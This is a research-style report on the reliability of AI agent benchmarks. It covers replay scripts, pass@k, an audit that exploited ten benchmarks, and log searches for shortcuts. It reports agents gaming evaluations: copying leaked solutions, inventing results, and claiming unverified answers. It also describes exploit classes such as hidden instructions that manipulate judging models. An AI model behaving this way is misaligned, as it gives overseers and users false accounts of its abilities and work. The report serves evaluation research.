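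OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of the tasks on this revised benchmark, compared with the 87% that OpenAI reported on WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues also changed the tasks, dates and grading procedure, so the difference isn't an inflation gap.

Prompt caching lowers the cost of rereading a model's history, but the model still has to decide what to do. Storing results, however, can replace the work that a benchmark is supposed to measure. In one speed test, the evaluator used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. An agent's program saved its results during the warm-up, then retrieved them in about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results would be a real improvement for a user whose inputs often repeat, but that time doesn't show how fast the program handles new ones.

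*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to recurring office work. The system stores the actions from a successful run and repeats them when a similar job comes up, filling in new text where needed. Before each click, it searches the current screen for a saved image of the target. If it can't find a clear match, it asks a model to locate the target or replan the task. Zhao and colleagues ran OSWorld-Verified tasks twice, with a different screen resolution the second time. Reusing the stored actions cut the median token cost by more than 90% and the median time by about 60%.

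An office that processes the same form every day would benefit from those savings. But if a developer submitted the second run as an ordinary OSWorld result, the result would overstate the agent's ability to handle new tasks. It would also understate the cost, because it would leave out the cost of solving each task the first time.

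## Can a benchmark be passed without doing its tasks?

EchoPath checks the screen before each click, but D'Oro and colleagues at Meta tested a program that repeats old actions without looking at the screen. They ran a leading model on a benchmark and built a script of about 1 MB containing the clicks and keystrokes from one successful attempt at each task. When a task came up again, the script repeated those actions in order.

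The replay test used OSWorld and MobileWorld, a set of 201 tasks on Android phones. Both benchmarks are static, meaning that every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so a button is normally in the same place during the replay as it was during the recording.

| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
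| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |

Half a point on OSWorld is about two tasks, so the script matched the model there rather than clearly beating it. The lead on MobileWorld is larger but comes from only 96 of the 201 tasks. D'Oro and colleagues left out 40 tasks that needed outside services they had no access to, 57 in two messaging apps whose servers were unstable on their machines, and 8 shopping tasks that failed in every run of every model. They give no similar breakdown for OSWorld. They also don't report how many attempts the recordings came from, although more attempts would produce more recordings.

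A blind script can beat the model it copies because its maker knows which of the model's attempts passed. If the model passes one task only on Monday and another only on Tuesday, the script can include both successes. Kapoor and colleagues described the same advantage in agents that retry until their answer passes a test. The model would gain just as much if the evaluator counted the best of several attempts.

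Replay also distorts cost comparisons. Recording five attempts at each of 361 OSWorld tasks with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $960, at the $0.53 per task that Aggarwal and colleagues measured for its low setting. The script then needs no model calls, so a chart that counts only the cost of each run would show it at $0, and the model that supplied its recordings would no longer be on the Pareto frontier.

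### Why replay scores the same as pass@k

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. D'Oro and colleagues proved that on a deterministic benchmark, where the same actions always have the same result, a replay script's expected success rate equals the pass@*k* of the agent it copies.

1. Let *p* be the probability that the agent passes a particular task in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
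2. At least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In that case, there is a successful recording to store.
3. The replay starts from the same state and repeats the same actions, so a stored success passes again. Without a recording, the script fails.
4. The script therefore passes the task with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging this over all tasks gives pass@*k*.

If an agent passes a task 30% of the time, the chance of getting a usable recording in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Twenty attempts raise this to 99.9%. In theory, enough attempts would produce a recording of every task that the agent has any chance of passing. But a task it passes 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would cost about $160 at $0.53 per attempt.

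The formula has to be applied to each task before averaging, because some tasks are much harder than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld and found a pass@10 of about 78%. In their tests with three runs per task, the same agent had an average success rate of 57.6%. If every task had that chance of success, pass@10 would be above 99.9%, but the agent failed about 22% of the tasks in all ten runs.

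Researchers don't know *p* exactly, so they estimate pass@*k* from a larger number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the standard estimate for one task is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose three of ten runs passed and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 91.7%. Each of the other 231 choices contains a success that a replay script could use. Simply putting the observed 30% into the earlier formula gives 83.2%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average.

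*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the standard estimate assumes independent attempts. Attempts would not be independent if an agent kept notes from one to the next, or if a group of runs all failed because the same website was down.

OSWorld also isn't fully deterministic. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller models' choices and ran each task three times, so on a deterministic desktop each task should have passed every time or failed every time. But one of the models, UI-TARS-1.5, passed 29.0% of tasks in an average run and only 20.5% in all three. Something on the screen must have differed between runs, perhaps because a window loaded late. A blind script wouldn't be affected by a difference that only changed how the screen looked, but it could still click before a window was ready. If 10% of an agent's recordings failed on replay for such reasons,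 a pass@*k* of 78% would give a replay score of about 70%.

D'Oro and colleagues consider pass@*k* a poor measure for computer use even when nobody builds a replay script. A programmer can generate five versions of some code, test them all and keep the one that works. But a computer-use agent's failed attempts can have lasting effects. If it sends a customer four wrong invoices, a correct fifth one doesn't undo the damage. An office that wants reliability needs to know how often every attempt succeeds. For a task with a 30% chance of success, all five attempts succeed only 0.24% of the time. Agent S3 succeeded in all ten runs on about 36% of OSWorld tasks, less than half its pass@10.

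### Are models replaying memorized actions?

D'Oro and colleagues conclude from the experiment that static benchmarks are "largely measuring whether the correct action sequence is known". The script's results alone don't establish this, because the script used recordings of actions that Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out. The model's ordinary OSWorld score would be misleading in the same way only if the model had learned those actions beforehand, for example from published successful trajectories in its training data.

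The experiment shows that an OSWorld score can't distinguish a model that reads the screen from one that remembers where to click. D'Oro and colleagues say that these benchmarks contain carefully designed tasks that test real abilities, and they want designers to change the starting states rather than abandon the tasks.

Some evidence suggests that models do more than repeat fixed clicks. On DigiWorld, a phone benchmark that D'Oro and colleagues built to vary its starting state, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%, while a script that replayed its recorded successes scored 6.9%. This doesn't rule out memorization on OSWorld, but it shows that the model can operate apps when replaying a recording rarely works.

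Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested OSWorld itself by changing the desktop's appearance. They moved the dock, the bar of program icons, from the left side of the screen to the bottom or the right. They also changed the icons, the cursor size and the time zone, and in one version the wallpaper. A script that replayed recorded clicks would miss every icon in the dock, and probably buttons in some windows that had shifted to make room for it.

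The models' scores changed only slightly on altered desktops. Three ordinary runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.2%, while a set containing one of those runs and two on altered desktops averaged 67.5%. The second average understates the effect because it includes an ordinary run. If that run was typical, the altered desktops lowered the success rate by about four points. The same calculation gives a drop of about two points for GPT-5 and a gain of about one point for Kimi K2.5.

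The results with these small changes are strong evidence that the models weren't only replaying screen positions, but they could still have remembered other things about the tasks. The instructions and files stayed the same, so a model that had learned which menu solves a task, or what the finished spreadsheet should contain, could have used that knowledge despite the new wallpaper. To test for this, researchers would also need to change the content of the tasks.

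### Search as a baseline

An agent can also do well on a weak benchmark without any recordings. Xue and colleagues built a simple search agent that passed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks. They drew the sample from all 15 of the benchmark's websites and judged the results by hand, so the score didn't depend on a lenient judging model. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Search worked partly because WebVoyager starts the agent on one website but doesn't require it to stay there. Akkil and colleagues note that an agent that fails at first can turn to another site or a search engine. Xue and colleagues also found that many tasks needed little navigation, possibly because a language model had written most of them by imitating existing tasks.

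The search baseline suggests that about half of WebVoyager required almost no use of a website's own controls, though readers who saw developers report scores near 90% could easily have assumed that earlier, simpler methods scored close to zero. The baseline doesn't show whether the leading agents relied on search for that half, since an agent may navigate a site even when a search would be enough.

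### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to earn credit by attacking a benchmark instead of doing its tasks. The agent studies how the benchmark awards credit, searches the code for flaws, and then writes and tests an exploit. The exploit must start the benchmark with its official command, without changing the benchmark's code before the run, and may use only the information and actions available to a model during an ordinary evaluation.

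In May 2026, researchers reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and a working exploit for each. The table shows how many tasks each exploit got credit for without completing them.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop applications | 369 of 369 |
| WebArena | Websites | 812 of 812 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 500 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Programming | 731 of 731 |
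| FrontierSWE | Programming | 17 of 17 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 5,000 of 5,030 |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 300 of 903 |

The Terminal-Bench figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists only 89 tasks for that benchmark. AgentBench was less exploitable than the others because it combines several kinds of task with different checkers, and the exploit worked on only one kind.

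Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the checker share an environment, so the agent can alter what the checker relies on |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solutions |
| Code execution | The checker runs text from the agent as program code |
| Judge manipulation | A judging model may follow instructions hidden in the agent's answer |
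| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected words, even if it is wrong |
| Logic gaps | The checker tests something easier than the task or fails to treat an error as a failure |
| Misplaced trust | The checker accepts results that the agent could have fabricated |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

Most of the flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. One flaw that affects the whole benchmark can be enough for a perfect score, so a high share of exploited tasks doesn't mean that an equally high share are faulty. In OSWorld, the checker for one task could run text from the agent's desktop as code on the grading computer. An agent that gained control of that computer could change the results of every other task, including those with sound checkers.

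For about 300 of OSWorld's tasks, the checker relied on files or other results from the virtual machine, where the agent could fabricate them. An agent could also score about 8% by declaring every task impossible without investigating, because 30 of the tasks really are impossible.

WebArena's perfect result needs more caution. The benchmark's main flaw was real, since the browser could open local files containing the expected answers. But the exploit also replaced the AI model with a program that answered the requests meant for WebArena's judging model. For some other tasks, a substitute website supplied the content required by the checker. An ordinary agent controls neither the judge nor the website, so these parts of the exploit seem to break the researchers' own rules. An agent with the expected answers could probably still pass many of the affected tasks, but the audit doesn't show that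 it could pass all 812.

The May figures are also higher than those the same team published a month earlier. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's April exploits scored 73% on OSWorld, about 98% on GAIA (a benchmark for general AI assistants), and at or near 100% on six others. The May audit covered ten benchmarks and did not include GAIA.

OSWorld's rise from 73% to 100% in a month probably reflects a better attack by the team rather than a weaker benchmark. The May exploit controlled the grading computer, which gave it access to every task's result. An audit of this kind gives a lower bound on how much of a benchmark someone could exploit. Even if it finds nothing, a more skilled attacker might succeed. Wang and colleagues also developed repairs and tested them by attacking the repaired benchmarks again.

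### Exploitable benchmarks and exploited scores

BenchJack's coding agent could read a benchmark's source code and revise its exploit after each failure, but an agent in an ordinary run has a task to do and may never look for the checker. The audit's percentages therefore measure what a determined attacker could achieve, and they can't be subtracted from published scores.

An agent that cheats may still exploit far fewer tasks than are exploitable. Wang and colleagues could exploit every task in SWE-bench Verified, but they cite a programming model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that had copied only about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the history of the code it was supposed to repair. The inflation gap could be even smaller than that share.

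The two OSWorld scores from the replay experiment are another example. The script scored 71.1% but would have scored close to zero without its recordings, so its inflation gap was about 71 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.6% on the same benchmark with the same weaknesses available, but nothing in the experiment indicates that it used them, so its inflation gap could be zero. Finding out would require reading its trajectories or running it again with the shortcuts removed.

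## How often do agents take shortcuts in ordinary runs?

To measure how often agents take shortcuts, someone has to read their trajectories, and there are too many for people to read. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs alone contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. So researchers use language models to search the logs, then check a sample of the results by hand.

### How a search works

The purpose of a search determines how much evidence it needs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a test with 40 hacking challenges worked as intended. One confirmed case of cheating would be enough to raise doubts about the test. Estimating how often agents cheat is harder, because missed cases and false alarms both distort the rate.

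Researchers then write criteria, called a rubric, for a judging model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some trajectories first and gradually turning the broad question "did the agent cheat?" into a list of specific conditions, rather than just asking the model the broad question. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's rubric for AssistantBench flags a run if its success seems to depend on leaked answers, forbidden tools, tricks specific to the benchmark or manipulation of the evaluator.

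The judging model also needs a description of the agent's task, since opening a file can be normal in one task and a shortcut in another. HackDetect, Shao and colleagues' search method, first uses the benchmark's specification to identify the intended task, the permitted resources and the information meant to stay hidden. It then picks out suspicious passages, such as one where the agent reads a private folder.

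A judging model examines these passages one at a time. It can open the run's saved files but can't execute anything. It decides whether the benchmark exposed something useful, whether the agent used it and whether the result earned credit. It must cite a specific event or line for each finding, and HackDetect rejects the citation if that event or line doesn't exist. Showing the judge only selected passages makes the search affordable, but a shortcut that looks like ordinary work may never be selected.

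*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, used at the data company Scale AI. One model judges the whole trajectory, and a second challenges its verdict. If the first model accepts a pass, the second looks for a violation without being given that verdict. If the first rejects a pass, the second checks whether the evidence supports the rejection. When they disagree, a third model decides. Resolving these disagreements changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

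Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people then label a separate sample of runs, ideally one not used to write the rubric. Researchers should also count flags separately for passed and failed runs, because a shortcut in a failed run doesn't raise the score. In one failed run, OpenAI's o3 looked for a solution that had leaked into a task's metadata but didn't find it.

A flag can also be correct but misleading, as *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found in an audit of automated detectors on arithmetic and chemistry tasks. For instance, a rule that flags every agent that opens a page of benchmark answers would flag an agent that saw the answer and ignored it. To measure how much a shortcut raised the score, researchers have to remove the shortcut and rerun the task.

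### How reliable are the flags?

Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of the leaderboard's flags by hand to measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision was 0.87 on 49 AssistantBench runs, 1.00 on 31 CORE-Bench runs and 0.94 on 36 TAU-bench runs. But these flags came from rubrics about following instructions and verifying results, and the researchers didn't report precision for the cheating rubrics. They also didn't measure recall, the share of real cases that are flagged, because false negatives are hard to find in long trajectories.

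To test whether HackDetect catches shortcuts, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 runs on the Frontier Science research questions and found that the agent had copied from the source paper in 38 of them. HackDetect flagged 29 of those 38 and 2 of the other 15, which gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. It also matched all 21 human labels on a separate set of machine-learning tasks.

HackDetect missed some cases, so it probably undercounts shortcuts on Frontier Science. In the labelled sample, it flagged 31 runs, while 38 had copied. If that sample is typical, the overall rate would be about 82% rather than the 67.0% HackDetect found.

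The precision would probably be different on a benchmark where shortcuts are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 runs contained a shortcut, and HackDetect had the same recall and false-alarm rate as in the labelled sample, it would flag about 8 of the 10 but also about 132 of the 990 clean runs. Only about one flag in 18 would then be correct. HackDetect's false-alarm rate must be much lower than this on some benchmarks, since it flagged no runs on several of them. Still, its precision of 0.94 on research questions is weak evidence of its precision on desktop tasks.

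People don't always agree on whether an agent earned its pass. Two of the Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on this question for 34 of them. Whenever they disagreed, the same person was stricter. The researchers' automated method matched the human labels in all 31 cases where the two people agreed in full, but those cases were probably easier to judge.

### Shortcuts on web tasks

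Kapoor and colleagues searched 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench and two scientific programming benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Eight is a small number even for the AssistantBench trajectories alone, which were only some of the 1,634.

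Not all eight cases inflated the score. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset but continued without using it. In another, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a paper but set out to solve the task properly. The agents may not have been searching for the benchmark, since a normal web search can return a page that contains the question and its answer.

Guessing seems to have been much more common. One task required ten years of snowfall data, but the agent found only some of the years and presented its answer as complete. In another, a review website blocked o4-mini, so the model answered from "external knowledge" without finding any evidence.

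The instruction-following rubric gives the best indication of how often agents took shortcuts. It covers runs in which the agent submitted an answer without evidence for every part of it, such as claiming that a bar was wheelchair-accessible without checking. Excluding runs where the agent declined to answer, the judging model flagged 44.7% of the successful runs and 67.0% of the failed ones. Its flags had a precision of 0.87, so if they were equally reliable for successes and failures, about 39% of the successful runs would contain a real violation.

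If a benchmark is supposed to test whether agents can find information on the web, passes that involve guessing are weaker evidence of that ability than they appear. But guessing didn't necessarily inflate AssistantBench scores by 39%. An agent may have found most of the evidence and assumed one detail, or it might have found the missing evidence with a few more steps.

Shao and colleagues ran HackDetect on 300 runs from an internal version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. It flagged 3 runs, or 1.0% (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 2.9%). This rate is far lower than the AssistantBench one, but the two aren't comparable, because HackDetect checked for benchmark flaws that made the score misleading, while the AssistantBench rubric measured whether the agent had evidence for its whole answer.

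The definition also affects Luo and colleagues' results. In one task, an agent needed information from a ranked list of artworks, but the page it fetched contained only the start of the introduction. The agent still stated that the work was number 17 on the list, claimed to have verified this, and passed. Luo and colleagues call this pass unearned, but not a violation, because they found no evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the grader. Their violation rates therefore leave out some of the guessing that the AssistantBench rubric would flag.

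### Coding and research tasks

On CORE-Bench and SciCode, Kapoor and colleagues found several agents that wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce a paper's results, DeepSeek V3 edited a failed script to include invented values. In another run, o4-mini couldn't complete the simulations, so it guessed which of two systems would use more energy based on how such systems usually behave. The researchers don't give a total for these cases, so it's unclear how often agents take such shortcuts.

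On TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service, the shortcut came from the benchmark's official code, not from the models' behavior. The code included an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, some of them taken from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when they found the leak by searching the logs, and they discarded all the results. They could not have found the problem from the final scores alone.

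HackDetect provides rates for more benchmarks. Shao and colleagues used it on 2,385 trajectories, and the share they flagged ranged from 0% to 67.0%.

| Benchmark | Runs flagged | Rate | Chosen because they looked suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 331 of 494 | 67.0% | No, but passing runs only |
| AutoLab | 24 of 36 | 66.7% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23 of 106 | 21.7% | Yes |
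| SWE-bench Pro | 14 of 130 | 10.8% | Yes |
| FrontierSWE | 4 of 42 | 9.5% | No |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 8 of 85 | 9.4% | Yes |
| NL2Repo | 9 of 104 | 8.7% | No |
| Terminal-Bench | 4 of 52 | 7.7% | Yes |
| WildClawBench | 6 of 105 | 5.7% | Yes |
| DeepSWE | 5 of 111 | 4.5% | No |
| BrowseComp, internal version | 3 of 300 | 1.0% | No |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 0 of 139 | 0% | No |
| Four other internal test sets | 0 of 681 | 0% | No |

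HackDetect flagged 18% of the runs overall, but this average is not useful because 331 of the 431 flagged runs came from Frontier Science. For the five sets of preselected runs, the rate among all runs on the benchmark is probably lower than the rate in the table. Most of the benchmarks test coding or research, and none is a standard test of operating a desktop through its screen.

The AutoLab rate is the share of tasks with an exposure, meaning information or control that made a shortcut possible. It includes exposures that the agent never used, so it doesn't measure how often agents took shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to write a fast sorting program, and the benchmark timed the program five times on the same list. A program could have saved the sorted list after the first trial and reused it, but the agent wrote one that sorted the list every time.

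On Frontier Science, by contrast, agents usually took the shortcut of finding the paper behind a question and copying its solution instead of working it out. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of 480 attempts, and Shao and colleagues judged 65.0% of those passes misleading. The rate for the open model Kimi K2.6 was 69.7%, but the difference could be due to chance.

GPT-5.5's success rate was therefore 59%, but only about 21% of its attempts were passes that HackDetect didn't flag. If the flags are right, its success rate without the papers would be between those two numbers. It would be about 21% if the model needed the paper every time it copied from one, and 59% if it never needed the paper.

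### The same model on different benchmarks

Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks, mostly of coding and tool use. They compared models from the same developer on tasks that all of those models had passed. The table gives the share of these tasks on which they found a deliberate violation.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.5% | 1.5% |
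| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5 committed violations on nearly three quarters of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks but hardly any of the Terminal-Bench tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents could often find the official solution in the history of the code they were supposed to repair. Luo and colleagues also cite an earlier METR study in which o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. A model's shortcut rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

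Violations generally became more common with each new model, then dropped with Fable 5.1 and Astra. Luo and colleagues caution against attributing the drop to better behavior because they didn't give every model the same access to the internet and the code's history. If the newer models had less access, they had fewer opportunities to cheat.

Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks. A model that stops using a shortcut may fail the task, and an audit of passing runs then leaves that task out. This explains only a small part of the drop in violation rate from 73.5% for Fable 5 to 11.1% for Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 still had a rate of 66.7% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

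The violation rate also depends on the number of attempts, because Luo and colleagues count a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it contains one. Suppose 20% of a model's passing attempts contain a violation. Its violation rate would be 20% with one passing attempt per task, but about 49% (1 − 0.8³) with three, if the attempts were independent.

NIST found fewer cases when it searched its past runs on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges. It found three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge using an answer from the internet, one where o3 did, and none for nine other models. The models made different numbers of attempts, so these counts don't show which was most likely to cheat.

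### How much did shortcuts raise scores?

Shao and colleagues could calculate an inflation gap, the score with a shortcut minus the score without it, for only five cases.

| Case | Inflation gap | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty answer | 1.00 | Audited run |
| EdgeBench had a loophole in its scoring | 0.859 | Reported by EdgeBench's designers |
| EdgeBench feedback revealed hidden targets | 0.835 | Reported by EdgeBench's designers |
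| A list's order revealed which variables were causes | 0.621 | Constructed test |
| Agents copied from Frontier Science source papers | 0.447 | Audited runs |

Of these cases, only the WildClawBench checker error and the Frontier Science comparison came from the ordinary runs in the audit. The Frontier Science comparison may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The table shows that shortcuts can have very large effects, but it can't be used to estimate their average effect. Researchers are also more likely to investigate a case and publish it when the gap is large.

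Reruns by Luo and colleagues show why a flagged pass shouldn't automatically count as a failure. In one task, agents had to turn an industrial robot's design files into a description of its parts and joints. Three models passed by downloading an existing description. Luo and colleagues then blocked internet access and ran each model three more times. Only Fable 5 passed, in one of its three attempts, by measuring shapes in the files to work out the joints.

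A programming task had the opposite result. Claude Opus 4.7 first passed by copying the official fix from the code's history. When the researchers removed that history, it solved the task by itself. It hadn't needed the shortcut, so changing its earlier pass to a failure would have understated its ability.

NIST describes a broader test in which Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of these benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%. This kind of test directly measures the effect on the score, including cases that a log search would miss. But agents may still find the answers on other sites, so some inflation may remain.

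### Completed tasks marked as failures

Scores can also be too low. Dong and colleagues audited five computer-use benchmarks and judged 15.3% of failure verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Completed but rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
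| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The errors had different causes. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers, including one that listed the right five book recommendations from a forum. On AssistantBench, the problem was usually the live web. For example, one agent searching for a restaurant got a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. WorkArena, which uses business software, had no wrong verdicts in the sample, but with only 24 runs, its true error rate could be over 10%.

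Two AI models judged every trajectory, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. On these 104, the share of verdicts that each model or group considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The overall figure of 15.3% therefore depends partly on who judges, and the margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

Without the screenshots, the judges also recognized fewer of the completed tasks among the failures. GPT-5.5 recognized 8 instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet recognized 6 instead of 10. A search for shortcuts on desktop tasks could similarly miss cases if it used only the agent's text and actions.

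Errors in the benchmark can lower scores on other tasks even more. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench and found faults in 25, such as reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

Agents almost never succeeded five times in a row on the faulty tasks, so removing that half of the benchmark was bound to nearly double the average. Kirgis and colleagues checked the faults by hand, but they began their search with tasks that agents rarely passed, which made them more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

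### Why the error rates can't be subtracted

The rate of wrong failures is a share of failed runs, while the rate of shortcuts is usually a share of passing runs. Subtracting the first from the second therefore doesn't usually show how much a score is inflated, because the effect of each rate on the score depends on how many runs passed.

Let *s* be the official success rate. Let *u* be the share of passes that the agent would not have earned without a shortcut, and let *f* be the share of failures in which it actually completed the task. The corrected success rate is

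*s*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

Dong and colleagues found that the agent had completed the task in 10.7% of failures. If *f* is 10.7% and *u* is 5%, an agent with an official success rate of 70% would have a corrected rate of 69.7%, because the two errors nearly cancel out. An agent with an official rate of 20% would have a corrected rate of 27.6%, which is more than a third higher.

Evaluators should remove impossible tasks rather than count them as successes, because an agent that fails one hasn't completed it. An agent can also wrongly pass a task without taking a shortcut, as when WebArena accepted an incorrect route time in the example from ddkang. An audit of shortcuts might not count this error, but it still makes the score too high.

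The published rates can't be used as *u*. A flag shows that the agent took a shortcut, but *u* counts only the passes that would have been failures without one. The rates also come from different benchmarks, models and harnesses, so subtracting OSWorld's rate of wrong failures from Frontier Science's rate of copying would not correct either benchmark's score.

Scoring errors could change a ranking even if they canceled out on average. An agent that takes many shortcuts may score too high, while one that solves tasks in unusual but valid ways may score too low.

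### An estimate for computer-use agents

These audits don't support a general estimate of how often computer-use agents take shortcuts. The closest evidence comes from AssistantBench, where agents sometimes found the benchmark's answers and often submitted answers without complete evidence. But the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and AssistantBench covers only web research. Kapoor and colleagues had run agents on Online Mind2Web but didn't include it in their log analysis.

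The evidence on desktop tasks is weaker still. Dong and colleagues examined only failed OSWorld runs, so their results can't show how many passes involved shortcuts. BenchJack showed that a determined attacker could exploit every OSWorld task, but it didn't show that agents do so in ordinary runs. The high rates on SWE-Bench Pro and Frontier Science can't be assumed to hold for desktop tasks, because they depended on solutions that agents could find in a code history or a published paper. OSWorld's public files could create a similar opportunity, but agents might rarely look for them while working in a spreadsheet.

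Researchers could get a useful estimate for one agent by reviewing its passing trajectories from a single OSWorld run. An agent that completes 80% of the 361 usual tasks produces about 289 of these. If 5% of them contained a shortcut and reviewers found every case, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If reviewers found none, the true rate would probably be below about 1%. The result would apply only to that model, harness and level of internet access, so researchers would have to repeat the audit for other agents.

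Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* announces checks of this kind. An AI judge will review every passing run in a submission, and developers will be able to challenge its findings. The Terminal-Bench team also plans to publish the judge so that developers can use it before they submit. For a desktop benchmark, the judge would also need the screenshots, and people would have to check some of the runs it didn't flag to estimate how many shortcuts it missed.

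## Is a cheap route around the screen a shortcut or good engineering?

In some passing runs on desktop benchmarks, the agent barely uses the application. Instead, it edits the file directly, types a command or sends a request straight to a web service. Such a run is called a screen bypass. Some researchers regard it as a shortcut, while others build agents that bypass the screen on purpose because it is cheaper.

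### How much of OSWorld needs the screen?

For its review of OSWorld, Epoch AI had one person sort every task by how much it needed the graphical interface and a second person check a random sample. They judged that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and that commands and Python scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%.

In some of these tasks, the user asks for the terminal, for example to force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. Other tasks don't specify a method. An agent can install an extension in the code editor VS Code by clicking through the editor's menus or by typing `code --install-extension` followed by the file's name.

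In one spreadsheet task, the user wants every blank cell in a block of four columns and 30 rows to take the value of the cell above it. An agent that works through the screen could find the first blank, copy the cell above, paste it and move on to the next. An agent that works through code needs the screen only to learn which file is open. It can then load the file with openpyxl, a Python package for editing spreadsheets, run a short loop down each column and save the result. Each additional blank cell means more clicking for the first agent but doesn't make the second agent's script any longer, and OSWorld gives both agents the same credit.

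Editing a file with a script has its own risk, because the open window may still show the old version. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 correctly edited a document's file, saw the old text in LibreOffice, concluded that the edit had failed and overwrote the correct file.

Newer agents can bypass the screen on far more of OSWorld than Epoch AI's figure of 45%. Li and colleagues reran the benchmark with a GPT-5.5 agent that worked without access to the screen, using only commands, code and a program interface to the browser. It passed 79.1% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for the same model using screenshots and a mouse. It also made 14.3 model calls per task instead of 29.0. The difference in passes is only six or seven tasks, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

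These scores came from a judging model, not from OSWorld's own scripts. The judge accepted any route that achieved what the user wanted, even if the original script checks for a particular application state. The agent without a screen might therefore score lower under the official rules. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a high OSWorld score doesn't require the ability to use a graphical interface.

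### The case for going around the screen

Someone who asks an agent to fill in a spreadsheet's blank cells usually cares about the finished spreadsheet, not how the agent filled them. Menus and buttons exist because people can't conveniently edit a file's contents by hand. An agent that can edit the file directly has little reason to imitate a person, especially if clicking takes longer and costs more.

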